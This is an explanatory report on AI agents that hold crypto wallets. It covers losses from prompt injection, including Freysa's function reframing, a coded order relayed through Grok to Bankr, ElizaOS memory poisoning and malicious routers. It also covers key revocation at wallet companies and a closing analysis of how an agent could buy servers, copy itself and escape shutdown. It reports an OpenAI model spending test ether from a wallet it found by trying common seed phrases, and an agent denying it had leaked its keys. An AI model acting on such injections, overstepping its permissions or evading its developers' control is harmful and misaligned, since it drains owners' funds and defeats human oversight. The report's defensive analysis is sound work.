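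One agent, Ethy AI, did nearly half of those jobs. Axelrod, whose tokens had once been worth $22.7 million on paper, reported total revenue of about $28,100. In February 2026 Virtuals also announced rewards of up to $1 million a month for qualifying agents. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the activity would continue without such incentives.

The token business still brings in fees. Virtuals' supported activities generated $529,198 in the 30 days to 7 October 2026, and its treasury kept $159,883 of that. The same data show no revenue for token holders. Virtuals has added a launch route called Occupy, in which people trade an agent's token against a tokenized company share instead of VIRTUAL. A separate option for standard launches lets a founder withdraw after a trial period and gives buyers conditional refunds.

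The ElizaOS framework remains open-source. A token also called elizaOS has replaced the ai16z token. Coin Bureau warns that wider use of the framework doesn't automatically bring income to the token's holders. On Virtuals, an agent can have a wallet and do paid work without anyone issuing a token for it.

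## How agents lost money

Token buyers lose money when prices fall, as with any speculative asset. Agents' own wallets have lost money for more unusual reasons, often without anyone needing to steal a key. One agent miscounted its tokens, another paid a stranger because of a reply on X, and a third published its private keys.

### A tip of 52 million tokens

In February 2026 Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI agent. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. The agent began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged on X.

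One of them, treasure David, asked for 4 SOL, then worth about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him about 52.4 million LOBSTAR, which was all it had.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, blames a crash for the loss. OpenClaw keeps the current conversation separate from notes on disk, which it loads at the start of every session. When a conversation gets too long, the software prompts the model to save anything important to the notes and then summarizes the older messages. This conversation failed before that happened, because one message contained a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed, and the provider rejected every request that included it. Pash had to start a new session. The notes still described the agent's personality and tools but didn't mention the 52 million tokens.

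He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It resumed tipping beggars but did not learn how much the wallet already held. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, then checked the wallet, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all. Subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it would have given the right amount.

Pash writes that knowledge of the gift existed only in the crashed conversation. But he also says the agent read the transcripts, so the model may have had the information and missed it.

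Pash's account explains why the transfer matched the agent's entire balance. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* instead attributes the transfer to a slip of three decimal places, with the agent sending 52,439,000 tokens when it should have sent 52,439. This explanation is appealing because the smaller amount was worth a few hundred dollars, but a misplaced decimal point would have matched the full balance only by coincidence.

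### What the tip was worth

The reports differ on almost every number. The agent posted that it had meant to send four dollars, apparently a confusion with 4 SOL. Marino and Juels give $100, but Pash's figure of about $300 fits the request best.

The agent's post and Finance Magnates valued the tokens at around $250,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788, which Pash seems to have rounded up to $450,000. The sources may have used prices from different moments. At Whale Alert's price, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens, so the agent sent nearly 1,500 times too many.

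Treasure David got about $40,000 for the tokens. SolanaFloor, a news site, reports that he sold all of them, while Whale Alert says he sold only some. Either way, he received about 9% of the higher valuation because there weren't enough buyers. For the same reason, $40,000 is a better estimate of the wallet's loss than $450,000, since Pash would have had the same trouble selling in a hurry.

Whale Alert reports that the price of LOBSTAR jumped 32%. Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, puts the rise at more than 30%, to a total value of just over $11 million. At that price, 5% of the supply would be worth about $550,000, which agrees with SolanaFloor's later valuation of the gift. Marino and Juels write that the mistake pushed up the price of SOL by 32%, but they appear to have confused the two tokens. SOL is the currency of an entire blockchain, and a misdirected gift of another token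 would hardly affect its price.

Pash doesn't say where he stored the private key. The agent could clearly get transfers signed without his approval, and nobody stopped this transfer. As far as the reports show, none of the tokens were returned. Pash kept the agent running, and it soon began paying strangers $500 each for tasks such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial without a phone. He says the publicity increased trading, and that the trading fees helped bring the wallet to over $300,000. Edge & Node raises the possibility of a marketing stunt. There is no evidence of one, but the detailed explanation comes from Pash, whose agent profited from the attention.

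### Text that gives orders

Lobstar Wilde made its mistake without an attacker. Strangers can also cause a bad transfer on purpose, through prompt injection.

A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it has fetched as one long text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read during an innocent task, such as summarizing a page. Algithami points out that attacks on blockchain agents often pay immediately, because a single exchange of messages can end in a signed transfer. Someone who tricks an ordinary chatbot into revealing a secret still has to find a way to profit from it.

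Freysa was a public contest in direct injection. In November 2024 its developers gave an agent a pot of ether, instructed it never to hand the money over, and charged the public a fee for each message. Much of each fee went into the pot. After 481 failed attempts, a player convinced the model that its function for paying out money was for accepting payments, then offered a contribution. The model called the function, and he won about $47,000.

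The winner never had the private key. The instruction telling the agent not to pay had worked 481 times, but one failure was enough to lose the money. The winner kept it because it was the prize, and the developers ran further rounds.

### An order from Grok

In May 2026 an attacker used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to give orders to Bankr, the trading agent that X had suspended the previous October. Bankr takes orders in plain language and creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's.

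CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how an attacker took tokens from Grok's wallet. The wallet had a Bankr membership NFT, which expanded what it could transfer. The attacker posted a coded message on X, reportedly in Morse code. Grok decoded it in a public reply, which contained a plain English order to Bankr. Bankr carried out the order and sent the attacker three billion units of a token called DRB, which CryptoSlate values at between $155,000 and $200,000. The original post has been deleted, so the Morse code detail is secondhand, but the transfer is recorded on the ledger.

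According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker himself had sent the NFT as a gift. If receiving a token gives a wallet new powers, strangers can change its permissions by sending it one, just as anyone could send Truth Terminal a memecoin.

Bankr said that it didn't hold the wallet's keys and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. The attacker influenced the text of one reply from the account without controlling the account or a key, and Bankr's software accepted that reply as the account owner's decision. Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer, BeInCrypto reports, so its software could have refused it.

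Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the team left out that rule when it rewrote the agent. The team has since added a stricter rule. Account owners can also stop Bankr from acting on replies on X, or restrict the access codes that programs use.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds came back. A group representing DRB holders disputed the claim that the attacker kept the rest as a reward for finding a flaw. The group called the incident theft and said he offered to return the money only after its members had obtained his personal details. By that account, the recovery depended on his carelessness about his identity, because Bankr had no way to take the tokens back.

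### False memories

An attacker can also plant text in an agent's memory that redirects a later payment. Patlan and colleagues tested this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* on ElizaOS, where a single agent may use the same memory for many people on several platforms. The researchers planted a false record through one conversation. When another user later asked for an ordinary transfer, in a conversation that showed no sign of the attack, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address instead of the one in the request.

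A plugin held the Ethereum key where the model could not read it, but this did not change the result, because the plugin signed the transfer that the model requested.

The researchers also built a set of more than 150 blockchain tasks, including transfers and trades, with over 500 attacks. Models were much more vulnerable to false memories than to instructions planted in the current prompt, possibly because a saved record looks like something the user has already approved. Defences designed for ordinary prompt injection, including programs that screen for suspicious text, gave only limited protection. Training the models further worked considerably better, and the trained models still performed well on single-step tasks, although many useful jobs for an agent take several steps.

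Lobstar Wilde's memory, by contrast, was missing a true fact. In both cases the wallet received a properly formed request and had no record of its own to check it against.

### Newer models

Models have improved since then, and *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gives some idea of how much this helps. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model on ten tasks each, using a test wallet. Six of the tasks contained a planted instruction, so there were twelve attacks across the two models.

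Eight attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction or refused the task. For example, both models ignored an invoice with a false address and a promotion for a fake trading pool. In two more cases, Haiku reported that it had tried to do what the attacker wanted, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked it.

The remaining two attacks produced requests to move money. The documentation for one task listed a fake bridge (bridges move tokens between blockchains), and both models proposed a deposit. The researchers' system, which checks transactions against formal rules before signing, blocked it, as did a simple list of permitted recipients. In a scripted version of the same attack, the researchers tried two ways of having a language model review the transaction, and the model approved it in both. The same deception may fool both the model proposing a transaction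 and the model reviewing it.

The list blocked the deposit because the bridge's address wasn't on it. If the owner had compiled the list from the same false documentation, it would have allowed the deposit.

There were only twenty runs, and the researchers had truthfully told the models that the blockchain was a test environment, which may have made them more cautious than usual. Still, the results suggest that a thief using simple traps will fool a good current model less often than one might expect from the 2025 experiments. They don't support giving the model unlimited access to a wallet, because both models failed when the false information was in a document they had reason to trust.

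### The control panel

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets and was built on Virtuals, lost about 55 ether, worth around $100,000, on 18 March 2025. The developers' account suggests a break-in, although people have often said that the chatbot was tricked.

The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) gives two conflicting accounts of the loss. It suggests that the attacker manipulated the bot with a series of posts, but it also quotes the account's maintainer, 0rxbt, who said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and described a "dashboard access hack". The dashboard was a control panel for the agent.

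In both versions, two "malicious replies" prompted the transfer. Most likely, the intruder entered them through the control panel, and the agent acted on the attacker's text without any stranger having persuaded it on X. 0rxbt had some reason to protect the agent's reputation, but admitting to a break-in was unflattering to the team. The team also paused the dashboard, moved to other servers and migrated the keys, which fits a break-in. It has not published a full technical account that would settle the matter.

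Marino and Juels call the incident a command injection attack, which The Block mentions only as a possibility. The term normally means getting a computer's operating system to run an attacker's commands, which is different from misleading a language model.

The agent's wallet was called a "simulation wallet" because the agent used it to build model portfolios, though the ether in it was real. The developers must have had some control over the wallet's keys, since they could migrate them. The intruder got into the system from which the agent took orders, and the wallet signed the transaction as usual, so he apparently didn't need to see a key. There is no report that any of the ether was recovered.

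### Between the agent and its model

An attacker can also interfere with the text that passes between an agent and its model. TEE_HEE's builders had to trust OpenRouter to forward text faithfully. Researchers at the University of California tested 428 such services, called routers. Frances reports in *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* that they paid for 28 and found the other 400 free in public online communities.

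Nine routers inserted malicious code into the requests that tell an agent's software which tool to run. Seventeen accessed login details that the researchers had planted as bait. One took ether from a researcher's wallet. Some malicious routers behaved normally for 50 or more calls before attacking, so a developer could miss the problem in a short test.

Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but most of the services sampled were free ones from public channels, so the figure is not an estimate for established companies. Nothing in Frances's report implicates OpenRouter.

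A dishonest router can copy a private key that appears in the text. Even if the key stays out of the text, the router can change the recipient in a payment request, and the agent's software then asks the wallet to sign the altered payment. The researchers singled out agents that act on such requests without human confirmation, which some developers call "YOLO mode".

### Fourteen wallets, two explanations

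On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the transfer from Grok's wallet, Bankr said an attacker had accessed 14 wallets on its platform. It halted all transactions and promised to reimburse every loss. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from one wallet, and that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000. The total loss was still unconfirmed.

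Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr. But one of the victims, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone had logged in to his Bankr account and thought the attacker had obtained the private keys.

The difference matters to the victims because Bankr could protect their wallets by changing its software if the attacker had tricked the agent, but not if he had copied the keys. Bankr told affected users to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and move any remaining assets. This was sensible either way, but essential only if the keys had leaked. Allred's missing login proves little, because the attack on Grok's wallet hadn't required one either.

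Bankr's promise to compensate its users is unusual among these cases because it didn't depend on catching the thief. A company with enough money can do this even when nobody can reverse the transfers, but an individual developer like Pash usually can't.

### Publishing the key

Owockibot lost the least money, about $2,100, by publishing its own private keys in February 2026. The agent then denied having published them, and its maker cut off its internet access.

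Owockibot could publish its keys only because it could read them. Anyone who saw the keys could then empty the wallet without going through the agent.

The agent's denial is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model answers from the text it is given, which may not include its earlier posts. The developer needs to check the posts and the server's logs. Cutting the internet connection stops further disclosures but doesn't protect keys that other people have already copied.

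An agent that finds a key can also misuse it without publishing it. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI model spent nearly worthless test tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use.

### When hiding the key helps

The table shows whether each loss would still have happened if the wallet had kept the private key out of the agent's reach and signed whatever the agent requested.

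| Incident | Reported loss | Would hiding the key have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Freysa | About $47,000 | No |
| AIXBT | About $100,000 | No, if the intruder only gave orders |
| Lobstar Wilde | $250,000 to $450,000 on paper | No |
| Owockibot | About $2,100 | Yes |
| Grok's Bankr wallet | $155,000 to $200,000, before the partial return | No |
| Bankr's 14 wallets | Unconfirmed | Only if the attacker copied keys |

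Owockibot is the only agent that clearly lost money because its key was exposed, and its loss was the smallest. Hiding keys could still matter, because Owockibot may have lost so little only because it had so little. Key thefts may also be under-represented, since victims often can't tell how a thief got in.

In the other cases, a valid signature authorized a mistaken request. An enclave or a split key would have produced the same signature, because neither method detects mistakes such as a miscounted balance. Something separate from the model has to check the payment itself, including every asset the agent can send. Circle's spending limits, for instance, count only its own two stablecoins, so they would not have stopped a gift of 52 million LOBSTAR.

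Hiding an agent's key from its developer too can leave the developer with fewer ways to respond to a break-in. AIXBT's team could migrate its keys after the agent was breached, but in a similar break-in TEE_HEE's builders could only have switched their agent off.

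## Taking a wallet back

After the break-in at AIXBT, its developers paused the control panel, moved the agent to other servers and migrated its keys. These steps do different things, though any of them could be called "shutting the agent down". A developer whose agent is losing money may need to stop the program, stop its wallet from signing transactions and recover the remaining money, and can do one of these without the others.

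### Stopping the program

Whoever runs the server can stop the agent from making any more requests by ending its process or turning off the machine. Another option is to cut off its access to the language model, for example by cancelling the program's API key with the company that supplies the model. The program then keeps running but gets no new text to act on. Any part that makes payments without using the model, such as a timer that buys the same token every hour, will continue to work.

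Neither step affects the wallet. The key still works for anyone who has it, including a second copy of the agent on another machine. Ending the process can destroy the only copy of the key, so it is safer to find out where the key is before turning anything off.

### Stopping signatures

The developer can also leave the agent running but take away its ability to make transfers. If a wallet company does the signing, she can cancel the agent's access code or change the spending policy so that the company refuses the agent's requests. If the money is in a smart-contract account, she sends a transaction that stops the contract from accepting the agent's session key. MetaMask's *Disable a delegation* gives the example of Alice, who lets Bob spend 10 USDC on her behalf and changes her mind a week later. After she disables the permission, any transfer Bob attempts with it fails.

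TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a similar design for the TON blockchain. The agent generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The user then creates a contract that stores her address and the agent's public key. She can withdraw the money, replace the agent's key, or set it to zero so that the contract ignores the agent's signatures. The wallet's address stays the same in each case. Until she acts, the agent has complete control of everything in the wallet. TON warns that nobody has audited the contracts.

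In each case, a company or a contract keeps a record of who may sign, and the owner can edit that record, whereas an ordinary address has none.

### Why nobody can cancel a private key

The owner of a leaked private key can't reset it like a password, because an ordinary Ethereum address is calculated from the key itself. A new key would produce a new address, and anyone with a copy of the old key could still control the old address.

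To take back a wallet, the developer has to move its assets to a new address, as happened with Truth Terminal's holdings in October 2024. She generates a new key on a computer the agent has never had access to, then uses the old key to sign a transfer to the new key's address. Each type of token normally needs its own transfer, and she may need some ether at the old address to pay the fees. The old key still controls the old address, but there are no assets left there.

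If somebody else has a copy of the private key, the developer has to move the funds before that person does. Everyone can see pending transfers before a validator adds them to a block, and Algithami notes that traders profit by getting their own transactions in first. A thief could watch for the developer's transfer and submit his own with the same nonce and a higher fee. Only one of the two can go through, and validators usually prefer the one that pays more, so the developer can respond by raising her own fee above his.

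Split keys are a partial exception. *Revoking delegation*, from another wallet company, Dynamic, describes how a user can cancel the key share that a developer holds. Dynamic "reshares" the key, meaning it creates new shares of the same key. In the earlier example, shares of 12 and 18 added up to a key of 30. The parties could replace them with 25 and 5, which also add up to 30, so the address doesn't change. Someone who kept the old 12 and then stole the new 5 would get 17, which is useless. Resharing works only if the other party deletes the 18, and it doesn't stop a thief who has already combined 12 and 18, because the key is still 30.

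### What the wallet companies offer

Companies differ in who may cut off an agent and how soon the agent loses access. The table draws on Cobo's *Freeze and revoke*, Crossmint's *Remove Agent Access*, Circle's *Command reference*, and Coinbase's *Update wallet secret*, *Policy Engine* and *Spend Permissions*. "Not stated" means the company's guide to that action gives no time.

| Action | Who can order it | When it takes effect |
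|---|---|---|
| Cobo: freeze or revoke | The wallet's owner | From the agent's next request |
| Crossmint: remove the agent's signer | The user, with an emailed code | Immediately, including for requests in progress |
| Circle: log out | Anyone using the tool on that computer | Immediately on that computer, but the session stays valid at Circle |
| Circle: change a limit | Anyone who can read the emailed code | Not stated |
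| Coinbase: replace the wallet secret | The developer, with two-step verification | Immediately |
| Coinbase: change a policy | The developer, or a program whose API key allows it | Not stated |
| Coinbase: cancel a spend permission | The account's owner | When the blockchain has processed it |

Cobo lets an owner either freeze an agent's access or revoke its agreement. A freeze leaves the agreement with the agent intact, so the owner can review what happened and restore access without approving anything again. Revoking ends the agreement permanently and invalidates the agent's API key. The agent can propose a new agreement, but it can't act again until the owner approves.

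At Crossmint, the agent can't remove its own signer. Each removal also applies to only one wallet, so a developer who used the same server secret for a thousand customers would need it removed from each customer's wallet.

Logging out of Circle deletes the credentials from the computer but doesn't cancel the session at Circle, which lasts 28 days. Anyone who had copied the credentials could presumably keep using them. An agent that can read the user's email could also log in again, which is one reason Circle tells users to enter the emailed codes themselves.

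To change an existing limit at Circle, the user has to reset the old one and then set a new one, and each step needs an emailed code. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC (2026)*, a guide from a trade publication, advises against a reset in an emergency because it "re-opens spend". This is only partly right, because a reset lowers the cap if the user had set it above Circle's default of 100 USDC a month. But a reset can also delete her list of permitted recipients, and the default cap does not cover ether or most other tokens.

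A very low cap may also limit the user's own transfers, because Circle applies its limits to the wallet, whoever makes the request. She can avoid this by first restricting the list of permitted recipients to her own new address and then raising the cap. The agent can then send USDC only to her.

A developer can quickly replace the wallet secret at Coinbase, but any other agents that use the old secret lose access at the same moment. The developer also has to keep the new secret off the server that caused the problem. A policy takes longer to work out. Coinbase refuses any request that matches no rule, so a policy whose only rule permits payments to the developer's new address would block everything else. However, an agent whose API key includes permission to modify policies could change the rule back.

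Coinbase's *Update policy* also lists a "paused" setting without explaining how it affects signing. It calls this the policy's "evaluation status", which suggests that pausing suspends the checks and lets payments through. A developer could easily expect it to block payments instead.

A spend permission is different because a smart contract enforces it. Cancelling it takes a transaction, and the agent can keep spending until that transaction goes through. According to Base, an app can also give up its own permission without asking the user.

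Neither Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* page nor Base's list of the wallet's seven functions includes a way to cancel an agent's access.

Many permissions also expire. According to AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions*, a user of a Coinbase wallet can authorize an agent for 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, but permission for a Privy wallet lasts until someone cancels it. On Polygon, another blockchain, an agent's wallet session runs for six months after one approval. Expiry dates are useful when owners have forgotten about their agents, but they are much too slow to stop an agent that is losing money.

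### What a stop leaves behind

The developer can't reverse confirmed transfers and can only ask the recipients to return the money. A payment that the agent has already signed may also go through after the developer stops the agent. Stablecoin Insider warns, for instance, that cutting off the agent doesn't cancel signed x402 payments that the seller already has. Circle has a command for cancelling a pending transaction, but it can help only if the blockchain hasn't yet confirmed the transaction.

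Allowances that let smart contracts withdraw tokens also remain active after a developer stops the wallet from signing, and Circle's policies don't cancel them. Cancelling an allowance usually takes another transaction signed by the wallet, so a developer who has blocked every signature has also blocked the cancellation. Moving the balance to another address protects it, because a contract can't withdraw tokens that are no longer there. But if a customer later pays $300 in USDC into the old address, a contract that still has a USDC allowance can take it.

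An agent with a suitable tool could also have created a new address and sent funds there. To get them back, the developer needs the new address's key, which may exist only in a file on the agent's server. In that case, wiping the server as a precaution would destroy the only copy. A developer who uses a wallet company may also have more than one address to check, since Circle allows each user up to five agent wallets and nobody can delete them.

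Copies of a key may survive in backups, logs or other software. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* advertises key export as a way to keep a backup elsewhere, and Circle's tool can import a private key from another wallet. Cancelling the agent's access at either company does not disable these copies. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze the balance at an address.

### The other $7,000

Suppose an agent has $10,000 in its wallet, and a fault makes it send $200 a minute to strangers. Its developer notices after 12 minutes and needs 3 more to act, so the wallet loses $3,000. An instant cancel button would have saved only $600, because the agent had already sent $2,400 by the time she noticed. What happens to the remaining $7,000 depends on who can sign transactions from the wallet.

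If the developer has the key, she can move the wallet's full balance, minus fees, to a new address. It helps to stop the agent first. If the wallet holds $7,000 and she signs a transfer for exactly that amount while the agent is still running, one more $200 payment by the agent would leave only $6,800, and her transfer would fail.

If a company signs the wallet's transactions under a policy, she can cancel the agent's access and leave the $7,000 where it is. A daily cap of $1,000 would have stopped the payments after five minutes, before she knew about them. She doesn't need to move the remaining money urgently, provided nobody has exported the key and no contract has an allowance to spend it. To move it later, she needs the company to be online and the policy to permit the transfer. The main danger is that the agent regains access. If it can read her email and log in again, it could spend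 the rest in another 35 minutes.

If only an enclave has the key, she can turn off the machine to stop the payments, but she can't move the $7,000. If the key was only in memory, shutting down erases it and the money stays at that address permanently. If the program had saved an encrypted copy, restarting it restores both the key and the faulty agent. If she does nothing, the agent will send all the money to the strangers.

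The developer might do better to cut off the language model and leave the machine running. If every payment depends on the model's output, this stops the payments but keeps the key in memory. She then has time to look for a way to get the money out, as long as the machine doesn't crash. She could try to persuade the agent to pay her, much as a thief would. A method set up in advance would be more reliable, such as a rule that lets her withdraw to a fixed address, or a timed release of the key like the one TEE_HEE's builders used for its account passwords. Either would weaken the exclusive control that the enclave was supposed to give the agent.

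If the agent has copied the key to another server, ending the first program may not stop the payments, and anyone who finds the copy can take the whole $7,000 in one transfer. A developer who also has the key should move the money at once and investigate afterwards. She might send $6,500 first, so that one or two more $200 payments wouldn't make her transfer fail, and then collect the rest.

If a company holds the wallet's key, the agent can copy its access codes but not the key, and the company can cancel the codes. If someone has exported the key and the agent finds it, the developer again has to move the money before anyone else does.

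The developer is worst off if the key was in an enclave and the program leaked it. Turning off the enclave then stops only the original agent. Anyone with a copy of the key can still spend the $7,000, and she can't move the money first because she never had the key. If the agent published the key, as Owockibot did, she can at least copy it from the post and try to move the money before someone else does.

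## Does a wallet free an agent from its developer?

A developer who can't move her agent's money can usually still turn off the machine it runs on. Some people who build wallets for agents hope that money will put agents beyond that switch, and some researchers fear that it will. Both have roughly the same argument in mind:

1. The agent has money that nobody else can move.
2. It spends the money on renting computers, without a person to open the account.
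3. It installs itself on those computers and keeps running.
4. The developer can no longer stop it, because she has no access to the computers.

The wallet matters mostly for the first two steps. Where the agent's program and language model run determines whether it can copy itself and whether anyone could then shut it down.

### Agents that pay their own way

Marino and Juels note that some enthusiasts imagine networks of agents forming self-sustaining economies without human oversight. Some of the infrastructure for this exists. Masumi, a protocol on the Cardano blockchain, gives agents stablecoin wallets and handles payments between them. A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, describes public registries where agents can find each other and check reputations.

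The builders have a good case for very small payments. For decades, hardly anyone managed to charge people a few cents for a web page. Allen and colleagues blame the effort of deciding whether each page was worth the price, because cheaper payment systems, including cryptocurrency, didn't solve the problem. A program can make thousands of these decisions under a policy its user sets once. The network company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI crawlers for access.

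But an agent that can pay for things may not earn enough to cover its bills. According to the same survey, cryptocurrency is still little used for payments, and its promoters need to show with data that agents do better with it than with ordinary payment systems. Spore.fun's agents came fairly close to what the builders describe, but their survival depended on what people would pay for their tokens. Marino and Juels give no example of an agent that has paid for its own servers, though they have good reason to look for one.

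### Two kinds of autonomy

Allen and colleagues think people who say a wallet makes an agent autonomous are confusing two meanings of the word. AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of strictly following fixed rules. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous because it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, and the survey calls this resistance execution autonomy.

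A program can have execution autonomy without intelligence autonomy, or the reverse. A contract that releases a deposit on 1 March has execution autonomy, but it only follows a rule. An assistant that plans a trip on someone's laptop has a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but it lacks execution autonomy because closing the laptop stops it.

Giving an agent a wallet doesn't make its model any smarter or stop an administrator from turning off the server. It does let the agent pay without waiting for a person to approve. The agent doesn't need a blockchain for this, since several companies now let agents buy things through existing card networks and bank accounts.

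Allen and colleagues accept a weaker version of the claim. A blockchain can process an agent's transfer the same way as a person's, whereas a bank might refuse it. This helps the agent make payments but doesn't keep its program running.

That seems right for an agent that merely has a wallet. But an agent might be able to buy execution autonomy by using its wallet to pay for servers that the developer doesn't control.

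### Money the developer can't touch

Most of the arrangements that developers have used leave a person or company with some control over the agent's wallet. Ayrey managed Truth Terminal's wallet, Coinbase and Circle can refuse to sign transactions, and creators on Virtuals own their agents' newer wallets.

An agent could try to get around this by generating a new key and sending its money to the new address. But if it does this on the developer's server, she can find the key in the server's files or memory. The money is out of her reach only if the program already runs somewhere she can't look, such as in an enclave or on somebody else's computer. The argument is therefore slightly circular, because the agent needs a safe place for its key before its money is safe, and it is supposed to use the money to get that place. The plan can still work, but only if the developer notices nothing until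 the move is complete, since she won't look for a key she doesn't know about.

An agent's independence also depends on which currency it holds. An issuer could freeze the agent's stablecoins, but someone would first have to work out that the address belonged to a runaway agent and persuade the issuer to act. Holding ether would avoid the freeze but expose the agent to price swings.

### Renting a computer without a name

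Large cloud companies normally want to know who their customers are, which has been an obstacle for agents. In 2025 Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well models did the separate tasks involved in spreading to outside computers. According to a summary by Allen and colleagues, the models succeeded at many of these tasks, including starting up rented machines and writing programs that spread themselves, but had particular trouble with identity checks.

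An agent might avoid the checks by using networks where individuals rent out their own hardware, including the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models. According to the survey, small jobs, such as running a model, should be cheaper there than at a cloud company, but slow connections between machines make very large jobs less attractive. Marino and Juels point out that someone who sells computing power through a smart contract may not know that the buyer is an agent. The seller has little reason to care, since the contract guarantees payment.

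So this step looks possible, but it depends on each network's rules, which can change. Sellers might start asking for proof that a customer is human. World, a blockchain-based identity system co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, could provide that proof. An agent could also pay a person to open an account, but that person could then close it.

### Fifteen months of rent

Suppose an agent reaches this point with $6,000. It pays $500 a month for a server and a model, and earns $100 a month from small jobs. It loses $400 a month, so the money lasts 15 months. The table shows how long the money lasts with different incomes and with a second copy of the agent.

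| Situation | Monthly income | Monthly costs | How long $6,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work | $0 | $500 | 12 months |
| A few jobs | $100 | $500 | 15 months |
| A few jobs, plus a copy that earns nothing | $100 | $1,000 | Under 7 months |
| Enough jobs to cover the costs | $500 | $500 | Indefinitely |

Copying itself to other machines protects the agent if one is shut down, but unless the copies also earn money, they will all run out of it sooner. If the agent keeps its savings in ether and the price halves in the first week, the savings will last seven and a half months instead of 15.

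Income matters more than savings. Jobs on Virtuals have brought in about $1.79 on average, so an agent would need roughly 280 a month to cover $500 in bills. That may be achievable, since Axelrod's reported revenue of $28,100 would cover those bills for more than four and a half years. But a runaway agent would have to find its own customers, preferably without its developer finding out.

An agent that can't cover its costs will eventually stop on its own, but 15 months is a long time to wait if the agent is doing harm.

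### What the agent has to copy

To install itself elsewhere, an agent has to copy several things, including its control program, memory and private key. These three are ordinary files, which it can copy quickly once it has access to another machine.

The language model is harder to copy. If it runs on another company's servers, the agent can't copy it, so a copy of the agent would still depend on that company. To avoid this, the agent needs a model that anyone can download, like the one Ayrey used for Truth Terminal, and hardware powerful enough to run it.

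Allen and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which existing models created a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. This shows that models can manage the technical steps when everything they need is available. The models in the experiment didn't have to pay rent, pass an identity check or get into a stranger's computer, and turning off that one machine would have stopped both the original and the copy.

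AISI's tests are closer to what the argument needs, and in them the models failed to copy themselves from start to finish. The survey concludes that models still cannot replicate onto outside computers. That conclusion deserves some caution because models have improved quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks agents can complete by the time those tasks take a skilled person. The survey cites METR's older estimate that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

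A failure in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, at least where the problem was a lack of skill. Identity checks are different, because a cloud company that requires a passport will also stop a more capable model, unless that model is better at deceiving the company.

### Who could still stop it

If an agent did manage all this, its developer could turn off her own server without affecting it, and she would have no signer to cancel and no way to recover the money. The owner of the rented machine could still switch it off, the company that supplies the model could refuse further requests, and a stablecoin issuer could freeze the funds. Each would first have to find out about the agent and decide to act.

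Decentralized hosting could also weaken these controls. Oasis, for example, runs programs on a network of enclaves. If the network can restart a program elsewhere whenever one operator turns off a machine, no single operator can shut the program down.

Allen and colleagues use the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Such an agent may have a wallet, but their definition doesn't require one. They describe two ways it could arise. Someone could deliberately release an agent designed to persist, or an ordinary agent could escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and copy itself. They consider it an open research question how to detect and stop an agent on infrastructure where no single party can intervene.

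A deliberate release looks more likely in the near term because it requires much less of the model. A person can open the accounts, choose the hosts and provide the first $6,000. The makers of TEE_HEE and Brick have already deliberately given up some control. It would be misleading to say that the wallet freed an agent released this way, since its developer chose to give up control.

### Would an agent do this unasked?

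Both papers give what researchers call instrumental convergence as a reason an agent might take the four steps. Money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so an agent pursuing an unrelated goal may try to get them. Marino and Juels also worry that training could encourage this, because a model may learn to reach its assigned objective by a harmful shortcut, and cryptocurrency offers shortcuts to many objectives.

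There is some evidence of agents using cryptocurrency without permission. On 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was building a cryptocurrency trading prototype. Its task included putting smart contracts on Sepolia, a network where developers practise with ether that has no market value. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it found. To get test ether for the network fees, the model generated addresses from seed phrases that developers commonly use, checked 362 of them, and spent from one that had enough.

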